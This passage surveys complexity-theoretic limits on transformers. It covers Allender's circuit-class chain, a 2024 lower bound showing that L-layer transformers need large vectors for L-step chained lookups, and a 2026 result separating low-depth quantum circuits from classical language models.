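Allender's result also shows that at least one inclusion is strict in the chain

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ PP,

but not which one. If the first four were all equalities, a single pass could in principle check permutations, formulas, graphs and polynomial-time programs, and P would have to be smaller than PP.

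Other unconditional limits apply to transformers of restricted size. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved one for text-generating transformers with L layers. The input contains L functions written out as tables, and the model must look up a value in one table, use the result to look up a value in the next, and so on through all L. For any constant L, the model's vectors need at least n^c entries to do this on an input of n tokens, where c > 0 depends on L. With L + 1 layers, exponentially shorter vectors are enough.

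The proof needs no assumption about circuit classes because it measures how much information the positions can pass to each other. It also does not bear on whether TC0 equals NC1. With L fixed, the task takes a fixed number of lookups, which even an AC0 circuit can do. The theorem shows that being one layer short can put a task well within TC0 out of a model's reach, unless the model's vectors grow with the input.

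In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) also avoid unproved assumptions by limiting the models' resources. They prove separations of low-depth quantum circuits from transformers and from diffusion language models, for both prediction and text generation.
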